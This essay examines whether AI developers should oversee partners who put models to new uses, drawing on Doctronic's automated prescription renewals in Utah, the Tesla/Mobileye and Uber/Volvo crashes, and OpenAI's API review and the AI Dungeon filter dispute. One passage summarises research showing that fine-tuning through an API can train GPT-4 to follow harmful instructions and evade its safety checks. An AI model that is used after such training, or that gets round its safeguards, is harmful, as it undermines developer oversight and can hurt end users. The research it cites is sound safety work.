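# Should AI developers monitor and intervene when partners put their systems to new uses?

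## What a developer can see and change after handing over a model

Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train large AI models and supply them to partners, the businesses and public bodies that build the models into their own products and operations. Partners usually know their own field far better than the developer does, and they decide what the model may do there. They can also change that decision later. For example, a model that at first drafted orders for an employee to check may later send them itself, without anyone reading them first.

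People disagree about what a developer is obliged to do after handing over a model. It could check who the partner is, watch how the partner uses the model, and warn, restrict or cut off a partner whose new use looks dangerous. Or it could leave all of this to the partner and the law. Supporters of oversight argue that a misapplied system can hurt people. Opponents cite the privacy of customers and their users, how little a developer knows about other people's work, and the power a private company would gain over decisions that are not its own.

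### From drafting notes to renewing prescriptions

Doctronic, an American company, has run a medical chatbot since September 2023. Patients describe their symptoms, the chatbot gives them information, and for $39 they can then see a doctor by video. *Toward the Autonomous AI Doctor* (Hayat, Kudrautsau and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers at the company, examines 500 consecutive urgent-care visits from the first week of March 2025. In each visit, the software took the patient's history and wrote a note with at least four possible diagnoses and a plan. A clinician received the note, spoke to the patient by video and decided what to do. The software's first diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of visits, and the two treatment plans were compatible in 99.2%. But the clinicians could read the software's note beforehand, and a language model, GPT-4, did the first round of judging,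 so both figures are weak evidence of how the software would perform without a clinician.

In October 2025 Doctronic and the state of Utah signed an agreement that lets Doctronic's software renew prescriptions a licensed clinician has already written. The signed document is still titled *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, 2026). Under it, the state will not enforce certain licensing rules against Doctronic for twelve months. The software may renew prescriptions for 30, 60 or 90 days, from a fixed list of medicines that excludes controlled substances, and it may not start or change a treatment. Doctronic cited the study of the 500 visits in its proposal, although renewing a long-term medicine is a different task from drafting an urgent-care note.

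Doctors reduce their review in stages. For the first 250 patients, a doctor reviews each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, a doctor reviews each one afterwards. From then on, doctors review a monthly sample of 5 to 10%. ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reported that doctors were still reviewing every order in July 2026 and that the company expected to move to fully automated refills soon. In March, eleven members of the state's medical licensing board had asked for a halt to the programme. The head of the board said its members had learned of the programme from the news.

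Hayat and colleagues describe Doctronic's software as built on large language models, but the agreement with Utah does not name the company that trained them. If another company trained them, that company is the developer and Doctronic is its partner. Doctronic signed the agreement with two state bodies, and no outside developer is a party to it. Each month, Doctronic reports figures on approvals, refusals and complaints to the state.

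The patient is the end user. There may also be an affected bystander, someone who never uses the system but is harmed by its mistakes. For example, if the software wrongly renews a muscle relaxant and the patient falls asleep at the wheel, another driver could be hurt.

Some partners get a model from a reseller, either a cloud company or a contractor, rather than directly from the developer. UpDoc, whose software helps adults with type 2 diabetes manage their insulin, seems to have been one of them. *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (Shrestha, 2026) cites a 2024 trade-press report that UpDoc used several language models, including OpenAI's GPT-4 through Microsoft's Azure cloud. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has since cleared an UpDoc product, but the agency's public record does not identify the product's model, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI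 is still a supplier.

### Four supply routes

How much a developer can see of a partner's use depends first on how it delivers the model. The most direct way is to run the model on its own servers and sell access through an API (application programming interface), to which the partner's software sends requests. In *Responsibility follows control*, a post on his blog, dri.es, Dries Buytaert, founder of the open-source web publishing system Drupal, writes that the provider usually keeps the weights (the trained numbers that make up the model) private, controls customers' access, and decides when to update the model.

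When a cloud company resells a model, it typically runs the service and holds the customer's account. The developer then depends on the reseller for information about customers, and will usually need its help to restrict one. Many partners get access this way. Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, for example, grew from more than 1,000 customer organisations in early 2023 to more than 18,000 by the end of that year (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025, *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*).

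A customer with secret or sensitive data may insist on running a copy of the model inside its own closed network. The developer then sees no requests unless the customer chooses to send records out. The developer can offer a new version, but the customer has to install it. If the relationship breaks down, the developer can stop support and updates, but the customer's copy may keep working, depending on how they set up the licence and the software.

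A developer can see and change the least when it releases a model's weights for download, because anyone can then copy, modify and run the model. As Buytaert points out, the developer can no longer withdraw every copy, monitor use or ensure that its safeguards stay in place.

| Supply route | Can the developer see use? | Can it change behaviour? | Can it cut access? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own API | Requests and answers, within the limits of its contracts; not what happens afterwards | Yes, by updating the model or filtering requests | Yes, quickly |
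| Cloud reseller | Only what the reseller shares | Partly, through new versions and agreed filters | Usually through the reseller |
| Copy in a closed network | No, unless the customer reports | Only if the customer installs an update | By contract; technically only if the copy depends on something the developer can switch off |
| Downloadable weights | No | Not in copies already downloaded | No |

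A developer has a limited view of how its model is used, even through its own API. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) studied 998,481 tool calls, the steps at which a model does something such as run code or send a message. Anthropic could not reliably link separate requests into one session of work. It also could not tell whether the financial trades that its model Claude ordered went through, or whether a person later reviewed an action. It could follow a piece of work from beginning to end only in Claude Code, its own programming product.

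In the Utah case, suppose that Doctronic reaches its models through another company's API. A request to assess a renewal might look the same to the developer whether a doctor was going to read the result before it went out, a week later, or never. The change that matters most to the patient happens in Doctronic's procedures and may not show up in the API traffic. A survey like Anthropic's would also miss it, because Anthropic left out groups of tasks that too few customers performed, and a new and unusual use starts with one customer.

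Many providers also let customers change a hosted model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on their own data. Williams and colleagues describe two experiments with fine-tuning. Halawi and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-4 through OpenAI's API to act on harmful instructions, evading the checks meant to prevent this. Qi and colleagues (2023) found that fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data could unintentionally weaken a model's safety training. So a partner may be running a model that is less safe than the one the developer tested, without either of them knowing.

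### What changes when a use changes

Repurposing means putting a system to a use other than the one it was supplied, tested or approved for. The original use of a drug or a machine part is usually documented. A general-purpose model has no single intended use, and the closest thing to a limit is the developer's usage policy, a contractual list of permitted and forbidden uses. A partner can follow that policy and still put the model to a use very different from anything either party has tested.

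When a system is put to a new use, the harm an error does and the amount the system does before a person checks it can change separately. The Utah list of medicines includes both vitamin C and apixaban, a blood thinner. The software handles both by the same procedure, but a mistaken renewal of apixaban can cause serious bleeding. Doctors check every renewal in advance for Doctronic's first 250 patients and none for later patients, though the medicines and the harm from any one mistake stay the same. Later review can stop a mistake from recurring, but it comes too late for a patient who has already taken the pills.

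Anthropic scored risk and autonomy separately, on scales from 1 to 10, and a task's two scores often differed. Fetching patients' medical records scored 4.4 for risk and 3.2 for autonomy, while trading cryptocurrency for profit scored 2.2 and 7.7. Claude assigned the scores from the context of each call, so they are better for ranking tasks than for measuring their absolute risk or autonomy. Few groups of tasks scored high on both, and only 0.8% of the actions looked irreversible. About 73% of the actions seemed to have a person involved in some way, but Anthropic treats this figure as an upper limit because Claude sometimes found human involvement where there was none.

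UpDoc has little freedom in a task where errors can do serious harm. A wrong dose of insulin can kill, but Shrestha concludes from the FDA's documents that a doctor sets the starting dose, the maximum and the rules for adjustment, and that fixed program logic then computes each dose. The language model probably only talks to the patient and collects the readings, though it could still do damage by recording a wrong number. If the model chose the dose, UpDoc would be a different product, even though the patient, the drug and the conversation might look the same. Below, "higher-stakes autonomy" means use in which errors can do serious harm and a person checks fewer of the system's actions before they take effect.

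### What a developer might be asked to do

Proposals for developer oversight range from a page of text to the end of a contract. In rough order of intrusiveness, a developer could:

1. publish limits: state what it has tested the model for, where the model fails, and which uses it forbids;
2. vet: check who a customer is and what it plans to build, before or during access;
3. require notice: oblige the partner to report when it changes the use, for instance when it removes a human check;
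4. monitor: look for signs of a changed use, either in usage metadata (the time, volume and account behind requests) or in customer content, meaning what the customer and its users send and receive;
5. ask: put questions to a partner whose use looks different from what it described;
6. warn: tell the partner, and perhaps regulators or the public, about a danger;
7. restrict: block certain functions, lower limits or insist on human review;
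8. withdraw: end the partner's access.

The order of these steps is only approximate, because monitoring intrudes a little on every customer, including the great majority who have done nothing unusual, while withdrawing access seriously affects a single customer. The steps also depend on each other. A developer that has not required notice and does not monitor use will seldom know whom to ask, and customers have less reason to heed a warning from a developer that cannot cut off their access.

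The steps a developer can take depend on how it supplies the model. A developer that releases the weights can publish limits, issue public warnings and require users to accept a licence, but it cannot turn the model off. When the model runs in a closed network, the developer may learn about new uses only if the partner has a duty to report them. A developer that provides the model through its own API can in principle take all eight steps, though monitoring is harder if it has agreed to zero data retention, which means it stores no customer content after the model responds.

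### Control, knowledge and benefit

Arguments for placing duties on a developer, and most arguments against, rest on what the developer controls, what it knows, or what it gains.

Buytaert argues that responsibility for a harm should depend on control. It should fall on whoever made the choices that allowed the harm, and several parties may share it. The developer is responsible for training, testing and the decision to release; the company that builds the product is responsible for what the model can access, which actions need approval and what the system records; users are responsible for deliberate misuse. Buytaert bases this on open-source software. The Drupal project is not to blame if someone runs a fraudulent website on Drupal, but it does control how it handles security flaws, and it prepares fixes in private before telling site owners to upgrade. On this view, a supplier that has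 lost all control over the copies can still have a duty to warn the people using them.

When the principle is applied to the four routes, a developer that runs an API has a greater duty than one that gives its weights away, because the API developer can still step in. A critic will object that developers could then shed their duties by giving up control. Buytaert answers that developers are responsible for the choice to release. But Buytaert, who openly favours open weights, would let governments block a release only on clear evidence that it would make catastrophic harm much easier and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger.

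The argument about who knows what tends to favour the developer. *Effective Accountability Along the AI Value Chain*, from the software industry's trade group BSA, divides companies into three groups: developers, integrators (which build a model into an application) and deployers (which use the application for a purpose). BSA writes that developers "generally lack information about how other companies deploy their AI tools." The deployer knows whether the use fits the intended one, can arrange human oversight, reviews the output and receives the complaints. BSA therefore wants the law to give each company duties that match its role, and compares this to privacy law, which separates those who decide why to process data from those who process it on instruction. In Utah, that would give nearly all the duties to Doctronic, which both builds and runs the application.

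How far this argument applies depends on whether the developer's ignorance is unavoidable or results from how companies write their contracts. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, took public comments on the question. Its *Ensure Accountability Across the AI Lifecycle and Value Chain* (2024) reports that many commenters wanted accountability to cover a system's whole life, with each company responsible according to its role. The Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, argued that checks before release may miss how a system behaves once people use it in a particular setting. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, wanted regulators to concentrate on operators instead, arguing that operators make the decisions that matter most to society. NTIA itself held that developers and their partners should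 both be accountable, and that developers should tell partners a system's intended uses while partners report back modifications and actual effects. A developer that received such reports would need people to read them, and could no longer plead ignorance in the way BSA describes.

A developer that charges for each request earns more when a partner automates more of its work, and it seems fair that a company which profits from a risky use should bear some of the cost of making it safe. But an electricity company also profits from everything its customers do, and few people would want it to inspect their factories. The public benefits from new uses too. According to Doctronic's proposal, all but five of Utah's counties are short of primary care doctors in at least some areas. If a developer cut Doctronic off, patients waiting for a refill would be affected first. And a developer that gives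 its weights away may earn nothing from a partner, so the argument from profit is weakest where the developer has also lost control of the model.

Williams and colleagues consider how lawmakers should handle the same division of labour. They define "downstream developers" as anyone who modifies another company's model, whether by fine-tuning it or by adding scaffolding, the surrounding programs that turn a model into an agent. Doctronic, whose system has more than 100 cooperating agents, would probably count if the underlying models are another company's. A partner that uses a model unmodified would not count, however dangerous the use. Williams and colleagues weigh three options. Lawmakers could regulate downstream developers directly, which would put the rules on the firms making the changes but require supervising thousands of very different firms, some of them tiny. They could require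 the original developer to guard against risky modifications, which keeps the number of regulated companies small but may push developers to forbid too much, and leaves a regulator with little it can do when their safeguards fail. Or they could pass no new rules, clarify how existing liability law applies and publish guidance.

They recommend combining parts of all three approaches: voluntary guidance for original and downstream developers, some duties concerning modification in any law that covers original developers, and direct duties held in reserve for downstream developers who can still raise the risk to an unacceptable level. They concede that there are surprisingly few verified cases of harm from a modified model, and suggest that this may be because harm is hard to trace to the modification.

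## Mobileye and Tesla, Volvo and Uber

Car crashes are better documented than cases involving modified language models, because government investigators examine serious crashes and publish their findings. Crashes in Florida in 2016 and Arizona in 2018 each killed someone after a company had built a supplier's driver-assistance technology into a more autonomous system. The Florida car was a Tesla with a vision chip from the Israeli company Mobileye, and the Arizona car was a Volvo on which Uber was testing its own self-driving system. Mobileye and Volvo were roughly in the position of an AI developer, and Tesla and Uber were their partners.

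### What Mobileye designed its chip to do

Mobileye's chips and software interpret images from a car's camera to recognise lanes and other vehicles and anticipate collisions. The company supplied 27 carmakers and had about 70% of the market, according to Reuters' *Mobileye Says It and Tesla Are Never Ever Getting Back Together* (2016). Tesla used Mobileye's EyeQ3 chip in Autopilot, a feature introduced in late 2015 that keeps a car in its lane and at a set distance from the car ahead. Korosec (2016), in *Mobileye Is Ending Its Relationship With Tesla on Future Self-Driving Car Tech*, called the chip a critical component of Autopilot, which also used radar, ultrasonic sensors and satellite navigation. Tesla said it had designed Autopilot itself, combining dozens of its own and other companies' components.

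On 7 May 2016 a truck turned across a highway near Williston, Florida, in front of a Tesla Model S running on Autopilot. Neither the driver, Joshua Brown, nor the software applied the brakes, and Brown died when the car went under the trailer. The crash became public around the start of July, and Electrek's *Tesla elaborates on Autopilot’s automatic emergency braking capacity over Mobileye’s system* then published a statement from Mobileye's communications chief, who said that automatic emergency braking was for avoiding rear-end collisions and that the systems then on sale were not meant to react to a vehicle crossing from the side. Mobileye planned to add some detection of crossing vehicles in 2018.

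Other companies' systems had the same limit. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, noted in its investigation of Tesla that a research project had validated such braking for rear-end collisions by 2011, but not for crossing-path collisions. Tesla replied that its system went further and, since January 2016, had braked for anything that interrupted the view of the road surface ahead, provided the radar signal was consistent with an obstacle. In Florida the trailer's radar signature looked much like that of an overhead sign, so the automatic brakes did not engage.

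Tesla had therefore used the camera's data for more than the braking that Mobileye described. This did no harm in Florida, since ordinary emergency braking would not have activated either. The greater danger was what Tesla let drivers do while Autopilot was on.

### The warning about hands-free driving

Mobileye gave its version in a press release of 16 September 2016, which Electrek's *Mobileye responds to the Tesla Autopilot drama again, only partly refutes claims* (2016) printed in full. It said that Mobileye's chairman, Amnon Shashua, had raised concerns with Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, about the safety of hands-free driving as early as May 2015. By its account, Musk confirmed after a face-to-face meeting that Autopilot would be "hands on", but Tesla then released it with a hands-free mode. Mobileye said it had always opposed hands-free operation "without proper and substantial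 technological restrictions and limitations."

Mobileye made the same claims in a securities filing, where a false statement can have legal consequences, but nobody outside the two companies has confirmed them. Reuters could not verify the exchanges, and Mobileye declined to provide evidence beyond the filing (*Mobileye Says It Warned Tesla Against Enabling 'Hands-Free' Driving*, 2016).

The owner's manual for Brown's Model S told drivers to keep their hands on the wheel at all times. But the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, found that above 45 mph Autopilot gave a driver with no hands on the wheel a first warning only after one to five minutes, depending on conditions. At lower speeds it gave no warning unless the car was taking a sharp enough curve. This confirms that Tesla allowed long periods of hands-free driving, but not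 that Musk had promised otherwise.

The NTSB calls the manual's instructions "soft constraints" and the limits built into the software "hard constraints". The manual and the software differed on where drivers could use automatic steering, as well as on keeping hands on the wheel. According to the manual, automatic steering was for highways with entry and exit ramps, but the software would have let the car travel at up to 90 mph on the Florida road, which had ordinary junctions. Mobileye was asking for hard constraints. An AI developer's usage policy is a soft constraint unless something in the software enforces it.

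Mobileye learned about the danger without monitoring anyone. It heard of Tesla's plans through ordinary discussions between supplier and customer, and soon after the launch, drivers were posting videos of themselves with their hands off the wheel. Musk complained about people doing "crazy things", and in January 2016 Tesla said it was modifying the system. By the time Brown died in the crash, Mobileye had known of the plan for about a year and had been able to see for several months how people were using the product.

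Mobileye's public criticism came later and in stages. The statement in early July covered only what emergency braking could do. On 26 July, Shashua announced that Mobileye's work with Tesla would not extend beyond the EyeQ3. He spoke of the need for very high safety in more autonomous cars and of Mobileye's reputation, but did not mention the crash. On 14 September he told Reuters that Tesla was "pushing the envelope in terms of safety". Two days later, Mobileye disclosed the May 2015 exchanges, sixteen months after they began and more than four months after the crash.

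A public warning in late 2015 would have reached drivers while it could still affect how they used the car. It would also have hurt Mobileye, because suppliers and carmakers rarely criticise each other in public and Mobileye depended on the trust of many other carmakers.

### Tesla's account

Tesla gave a different account on 15 September, in a statement reproduced in Electrek's *Tesla responds to Mobileye’s comments on Autopilot*. It said Mobileye had found out that Tesla was developing its own vision system and tried to make it stop. In late July, according to Tesla, Mobileye set conditions for continuing to supply the existing chip: a retroactive price rise, very unfavourable terms, and a ban on using data from the cars' cameras for anything except improving Mobileye's products. Mobileye also wanted Tesla to collaborate on its vision systems and buy them until cars reached at least level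 4, the second-highest level of driving automation. Tesla said it refused, and that Mobileye then presented a commercial split as a matter of safety.

Mobileye answered that it knew little about Tesla's vision work except that Tesla had a small team. But Electrek observed that Mobileye did not directly deny threatening to cut off the chips. Tesla also argued that Autopilot's hands-on-wheel rules were much like those of other carmakers' systems, many of which used Mobileye's technology. If that was true, Mobileye had reason to complain about other customers too.

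Some facts support each side's account. Korosec reported in July that Tesla planned to replace Mobileye's software with its own, according to a source inside Tesla, which gave Mobileye a commercial grievance. But Mobileye had little need to fight for the sales, since it expected only about 1% of its 2016 revenue to come from Tesla, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Why Mobileye Is Parting Ways With Tesla* (2016). The data from Tesla's cars may have been worth more to Mobileye than the sales.

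Mobileye may have been both sincerely worried about safety and angry at losing a customer. A supplier that can stop a dangerous use can also use that power to extract better terms, and outsiders may not be able to tell from its public statements which it is doing. Mobileye's objection would have been easier to believe if the company had put it on record when Autopilot launched, before the quarrel over Tesla's vision system became public.

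### Leaving without preventing harm

Mobileye had considerable leverage over Tesla in 2016. Tesla's existing cars depended on Mobileye's chip, Tesla was not yet using a replacement, and Mobileye could do without Tesla's business. If Mobileye had refused to ship more chips until the software required hands on the wheel, it might have held up Tesla's production. According to Tesla, Mobileye did threaten its chip supply, but to get better terms, not to make the software safer.

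The split did not affect the existing product. Shashua said shipments of the EyeQ3 would continue for the "near future" and "maybe even the longer future", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Automotive tech firm Mobileye will end its partnership with Tesla* (2016). Mobileye also promised to keep supporting Autopilot, including a significant upgrade to crash avoidance and automatic steering. After the announcement, Tesla's customers still had the same chip and could still take their hands off the wheel. Mobileye gave up its part in later, more autonomous versions, and Tesla went ahead with those using its own technology, much as a business can move its software from one AI provider to another.

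Continuing to support the chip was probably better for drivers than abandoning it. Many people already owned these cars, and cutting off support would have denied them the promised improvements. It might also have increased the risk to them, at least until Tesla had a replacement.

Tesla did tighten its rules that year. On 11 September it announced an update that made warnings harder to ignore, and Musk said the changes would probably have prevented Brown's death. Drivers could still take their hands off the wheel for up to three minutes when following another car at highway speed. Shashua first attacked Tesla publicly three days after the announcement, so his criticism that day cannot have caused the change. The crash and NHTSA's investigation are more likely causes, though Mobileye says it had been pressing Tesla in private since the launch.

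Tesla also disputed that Autopilot was making driving more dangerous. It said Brown's was the first known death in 130 million miles on Autopilot, against an average of one death per 60 million miles for all vehicles worldwide. One death is too few to establish a rate, and Tesla was comparing new cars, driven mainly on highways, with vehicles of every age on every kind of road. Still, a supplier who pulls out of a product because it looks dangerous may be wrong about its overall effect on safety.

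Shashua said the split was partly about reputation, because being associated with Tesla's approach would hurt Mobileye and the whole industry. That can be a good reason to leave. A company may decline to take part in something it considers reckless even if its refusal saves nobody, just as a doctor may refuse to perform an operation that another doctor will carry out. But leaving prevents harm only if the partner cannot easily replace the supplier or will change course to keep it, and Tesla was already preparing to do without Mobileye.

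The NTSB later concluded that the driver's inattention and overreliance on automation were among the causes of the Florida crash, according to its report on the Arizona crash, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). It asked six carmakers, which build the whole car and decide how long a driver may look away, to find better ways to detect when drivers weren't paying attention and alert them. By 2019 most had replied with plans.

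### The braking that was off in Tempe

Uber's self-driving division was testing its software on public roads in a modified Volvo XC90. The car drove itself along routes that Uber had mapped, while an employee sat in the driver's seat to take over if necessary. At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, the car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road outside a crosswalk.

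Uber's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. But the software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object. Each time it did, it discarded her previous positions, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. Uber's engineers also had not designed the software to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber's drivers regularly encountered them.

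The software detected an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to delay emergency braking for one second, in case of a false alarm. After that second, it would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision entirely, which was no longer possible. The system sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The employee, who had been streaming a video on her phone, took hold of the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before the car struck Herzberg at 39 mph.

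Volvo had equipped the car with City Safety, a collision warning and automatic emergency braking system that could recognise pedestrians and cyclists. It worked normally when a person was driving. When Uber's system took over, City Safety and Volvo's other driver-assistance functions switched off automatically, while the airbags and seat-belt tensioners stayed on. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a technical report from the same investigation, Volvo had given Uber the access it needed to disable the driver-assistance functions in this way.

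Both companies gave NTSB the same two reasons for turning off Volvo's system. Volvo's and Uber's radars used the same frequencies, so each could misread the other's signals. The brakes also had no rule for which system's commands took priority if both sent them at once. Leaving Volvo's system on, with no other changes, might therefore have created other dangers.

The NTSB accepted that the problem was technical but criticised Uber for removing a layer of protection without fully replacing it. Volvo's system would brake to soften a collision it could no longer avoid, whereas Uber's would not. Uber had removed another layer about five months earlier, when it went from two employees in each car to one. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and begin to react.

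After the crash, Volvo simulated what its own system would have done in 20 versions of Herzberg's path, varying her walking speed and angle. In the simulation, the warning sounded 2.5 seconds before the point of impact, and the brakes engaged 1.4 seconds before it. Even if the driver did nothing, the car avoided her in 17 of the 20 versions, because slowing down gave her time to get clear. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 mph.

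Those results come from a company with an interest in the answer, and the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly and that Herzberg walked in a straight line at a steady speed. The car was also going 43 to 44 mph when Volvo's brakes would have engaged, and according to the NTSB, the system could only deal with pedestrians at speeds up to 43 mph. But Thatcham Research, a British organisation, reproduced the crash on a closed track with a standard XC90 and a moving dummy pushing a bicycle, and the car either missed the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it. Volvo's system would therefore probably have saved Herzberg's life or at least made the impact much less severe.

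### Where responsibility fell

The NTSB, which does not decide legal fault, found that the probable cause was the driver's failure to watch the road. It listed as contributing factors Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its drivers, Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing, and Herzberg's drug impairment and where she crossed the road. It made recommendations to Uber, Arizona, NHTSA and an association of motor vehicle administrators, but none to Volvo.

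Public rules would have been little help to a supplier that wanted to leave the matter to the law, because Arizona did not require companies to apply for permission to test and NHTSA's guidance on automated driving was voluntary.

Ryan, Porter and colleagues (2023), in *What's my role?*, a working paper from the University of York, used the crash to test a method for mapping responsibility. They break an accident down into statements that a particular actor is responsible for a particular decision, action or omission. For each statement, they ask which kind of responsibility applies: having the task, helping to cause the outcome, being legally liable, or deserving moral blame. They then label what went wrong with each task with set words such as "late", "missing" or "overloaded".

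Ryan and colleagues treat the decision to switch off the automatic braking as Uber's. They say it helped cause the crash and was relevant to Uber's duty to follow good practice in assessing risks, but that its legal consequences were "not tested". Prosecutors said in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable, and Uber settled with Herzberg's family out of court. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment. Ryan and colleagues warn that the human operator of an automated system can become a "liability sink", who takes the blame for decisions other people made.

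They mention Volvo as the supplier of the car but give it no task in the analysis, though their method allows for one. Volvo gave Uber the access needed to switch off City Safety, which helped make the outcome possible. Someone should also have checked, before the first test drive, that Uber's replacement could brake at least as well. In the method's terms, that task was "missing" or "insufficient". Uber was the obvious company to do it because it knew its own software, but Volvo knew better than anyone what Uber would lose by switching off City Safety.

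Volvo's suppliers were further removed from Uber's tests. Aptiv provided technology for Volvo's driver-assistance system, and Mobileye, by then owned by Intel, supplied Aptiv. The National's *Uber turned off Volvo crash prevention system before fatal accident* reported that Aptiv spoke up after the crash to keep its products from being blamed. Neither supplier could have stopped Uber's tests directly, and a developer whose model reaches a customer through two resellers would be in much the same position.

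### What Volvo could have changed

Volvo knew its automatic braking would be off during the tests because it had helped arrange this. It may not have known how Uber's software would behave in an emergency or that Uber had halved the crew, both of which the NTSB treats as Uber's own choices. Volvo could have asked about both, and Uber's request for access to Volvo's safety systems was a natural time to do so.

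Volvo also had leverage, because Uber needed its cooperation to make Volvo's safety systems work with Uber's software. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, nine months after the crash, Volvo's collision warning and emergency braking stayed on while Uber's software drove. Uber had moved its radars to another frequency, and engineers from the two companies had worked out when each system's braking command should take priority. The NTSB concluded that these changes made testing safer.

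Simply refusing Uber access would have been less useful. Uber might have run both systems at once, with the conflicts the engineers feared, or bought cars from another manufacturer and switched off their automatic braking instead. Volvo would have stayed out of the project, but pedestrians in Tempe might have been no safer.

Volvo could have reduced the risk more by granting access only if Uber kept City Safety running or showed that its own system braked at least as well. This condition would have delayed Uber's tests while engineers dealt with the radars and the brakes, and Uber might have gone to another carmaker to avoid the delay. But it would have required only a brake test before the cars went on the road, not surveillance of Uber's operations. An AI developer has a similar choice when a customer asks it to turn off a safety filter that interferes with the customer's product.

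## OpenAI and the companies that build on its API

Uber needed Volvo's help to switch off the car's automatic braking, and Volvo could have set conditions at that point. Until 2023 OpenAI could also set conditions for its API customers, because in principle every product built on its models needed its approval before launch. It then stopped reviewing products in advance and began checking the traffic of live products for problems.

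### Approval before launch

OpenAI opened its API in June 2020 to sell access to GPT-3, a language model that continues whatever text it receives. It chose an API over publishing the weights partly to keep control. In a Q&A updated that September, OpenAI wrote that it could not easily predict what people would do with its models, and that an API let it respond to misuse and widen access gradually.

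At first OpenAI admitted only customers it had chosen. Each application then had to pass OpenAI's review before launch. The review covered whether OpenAI supported that kind of use, how risky and open-ended the application was, who would use it, and how the partner planned to deal with misuse. OpenAI was most wary of open-ended applications, which let people generate large amounts of text from any prompt. A partner could make such a product safer by, for example, having a person check the output, filtering it, or limiting it to one topic. OpenAI said it would cut off applications that had too few safeguards or were meant to do harm.

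OpenAI's *GPT-3 powers the next generation of apps* (2021) reported that by March 2021 more than 300 applications were live and tens of thousands of people and companies were building on the API. That November, OpenAI (2021) dropped its waiting list, letting anyone in a supported country start experimenting immediately, but it kept the review before launch. Axios' *OpenAI's GPT-3 gets a little bit more open* (2021) reported that the review applied to products operating at scale. OpenAI's Peter Welinder told Axios that the company had so far found a very low rate of misuse.

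OpenAI often found misuse it had not expected. *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reports that the company had stopped hundreds of people or groups from misusing GPT-3. OpenAI had prepared mainly for political disinformation, but it also found spam for dubious medical products and people acting out racist fantasies. It had capped the length of the model's answers for fear of long fake articles, but a pilot study later found that such caps made little difference to how often people broke the rules. OpenAI also admitted that it had been slow to act where it had no clear policy. Reviewers with a list of questions would have had the same difficulty, since they ask about the dangers they already have in mind.

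OpenAI ended the review on 1 March 2023, the day it began selling access to the model behind ChatGPT. In TechCrunch's *Addressing criticism, OpenAI will no longer use customer data*, a spokesperson said that OpenAI had approved the great majority of applications anyway, and that its monitoring had improved a lot over the past year. Partners could now launch without waiting for approval, and OpenAI would watch their traffic and investigate anything that looked wrong. TechCrunch pointed out that the change also let OpenAI take on customers faster while it was under pressure to make a profit.

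On the same day, OpenAI promised not to train its models on API customers' data unless they agreed, and to keep the data for 30 days, or less for some customers. So it began to rely more on monitoring customers' content at the same time as it offered them more privacy.

### AI Dungeon's private stories

Latitude, a Utah start-up, launched the game AI Dungeon in December 2019. Players type what their character does or says, and a language model writes what happens next. The game first ran on an older OpenAI model that anyone could download, then moved to GPT-3 in July 2020. OpenAI promoted it as an example of what its technology could do. Wired's *It Began as an AI-Fueled Dungeon Game. It Got Much Darker* (2021) reported that OpenAI made most customers use its filters against profanity, hate speech and sexual content, but exempted Latitude.

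This exception was strange because AI Dungeon was about as open-ended as a product can be, and OpenAI had treated open-ended products as the easiest to misuse in its own review. Players had also been pointing out online since the game's first months that it sometimes put children into sexual scenes. OpenAI could have learned this in 2020 by reading the players' forums.

OpenAI and Latitude give different accounts of who first raised the problem. OpenAI told Wired that in April 2021 a new monitoring system showed that some players were prompting the game to write sexual stories about children, and that it asked Latitude to act immediately. In a later account, AI Dungeon's *OpenAI and Filters*, Latitude says it learned early in 2021 that players were publishing such stories, and that it started the talks with OpenAI. Both accounts may be true, since Latitude may have noticed published stories,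 while OpenAI's system could also detect private ones.

Latitude agreed that the game must not produce this material but complains about how little time it had. It says OpenAI gave it a choice between building its own filter very quickly and adopting OpenAI's, which would also have blocked sex between adults and the fantasy violence common in adventure games. Latitude believed that OpenAI might shut the game down if it did neither. It built its own filter and switched it on in late April without telling players first. An OpenAI spokesperson told Wired soon afterwards that Latitude now had to use OpenAI's filtering technology.

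Latitude's filter made many mistakes. One player could not mention an "8-year-old laptop" without a warning. Another, playing a mother, could not hug her children goodbye before work, according to Vice's *Text Adventure Game Community In Chaos Over Moderators Reading Their Erotica*. When the filter flagged a story, a Latitude employee could read it. The employee was supposed to stop there if the flag was wrong, but might go on to read the player's other stories if it looked right.

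Players had assumed that nobody would read what they wrote. A security researcher who had found a way into the game's data examined 188,000 adventures, and 31% contained sexually explicit words. Some players used the game to work through painful experiences. One, who had been sexually abused as a child, told Vice that the new system was like discovering "a hidden camera in the bedroom". Utah Business reported in *Latitude Games' AI Dungeon was changing the face of AI-generated content* that the game's rating in Google's app store, once as high as 4.8 out of 5, fell to 2.6.

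In 2021 Latitude told players that it was reviewing stories by hand to improve the filter, enforce its own policies and comply with the law, so players directed most of their anger at Latitude. The company now says that it had to review the stories to stay within OpenAI's rules.

The bans were also unfair because Latitude's first filter imposed some of them automatically and by mistake. Players discovered unsafe text in the data Latitude had used to fine-tune the model, and Latitude says it then found such text in OpenAI's original model too. The game could therefore write a forbidden scene without a player asking for it, and Latitude admits that it sometimes banned players for content they hadn't written.

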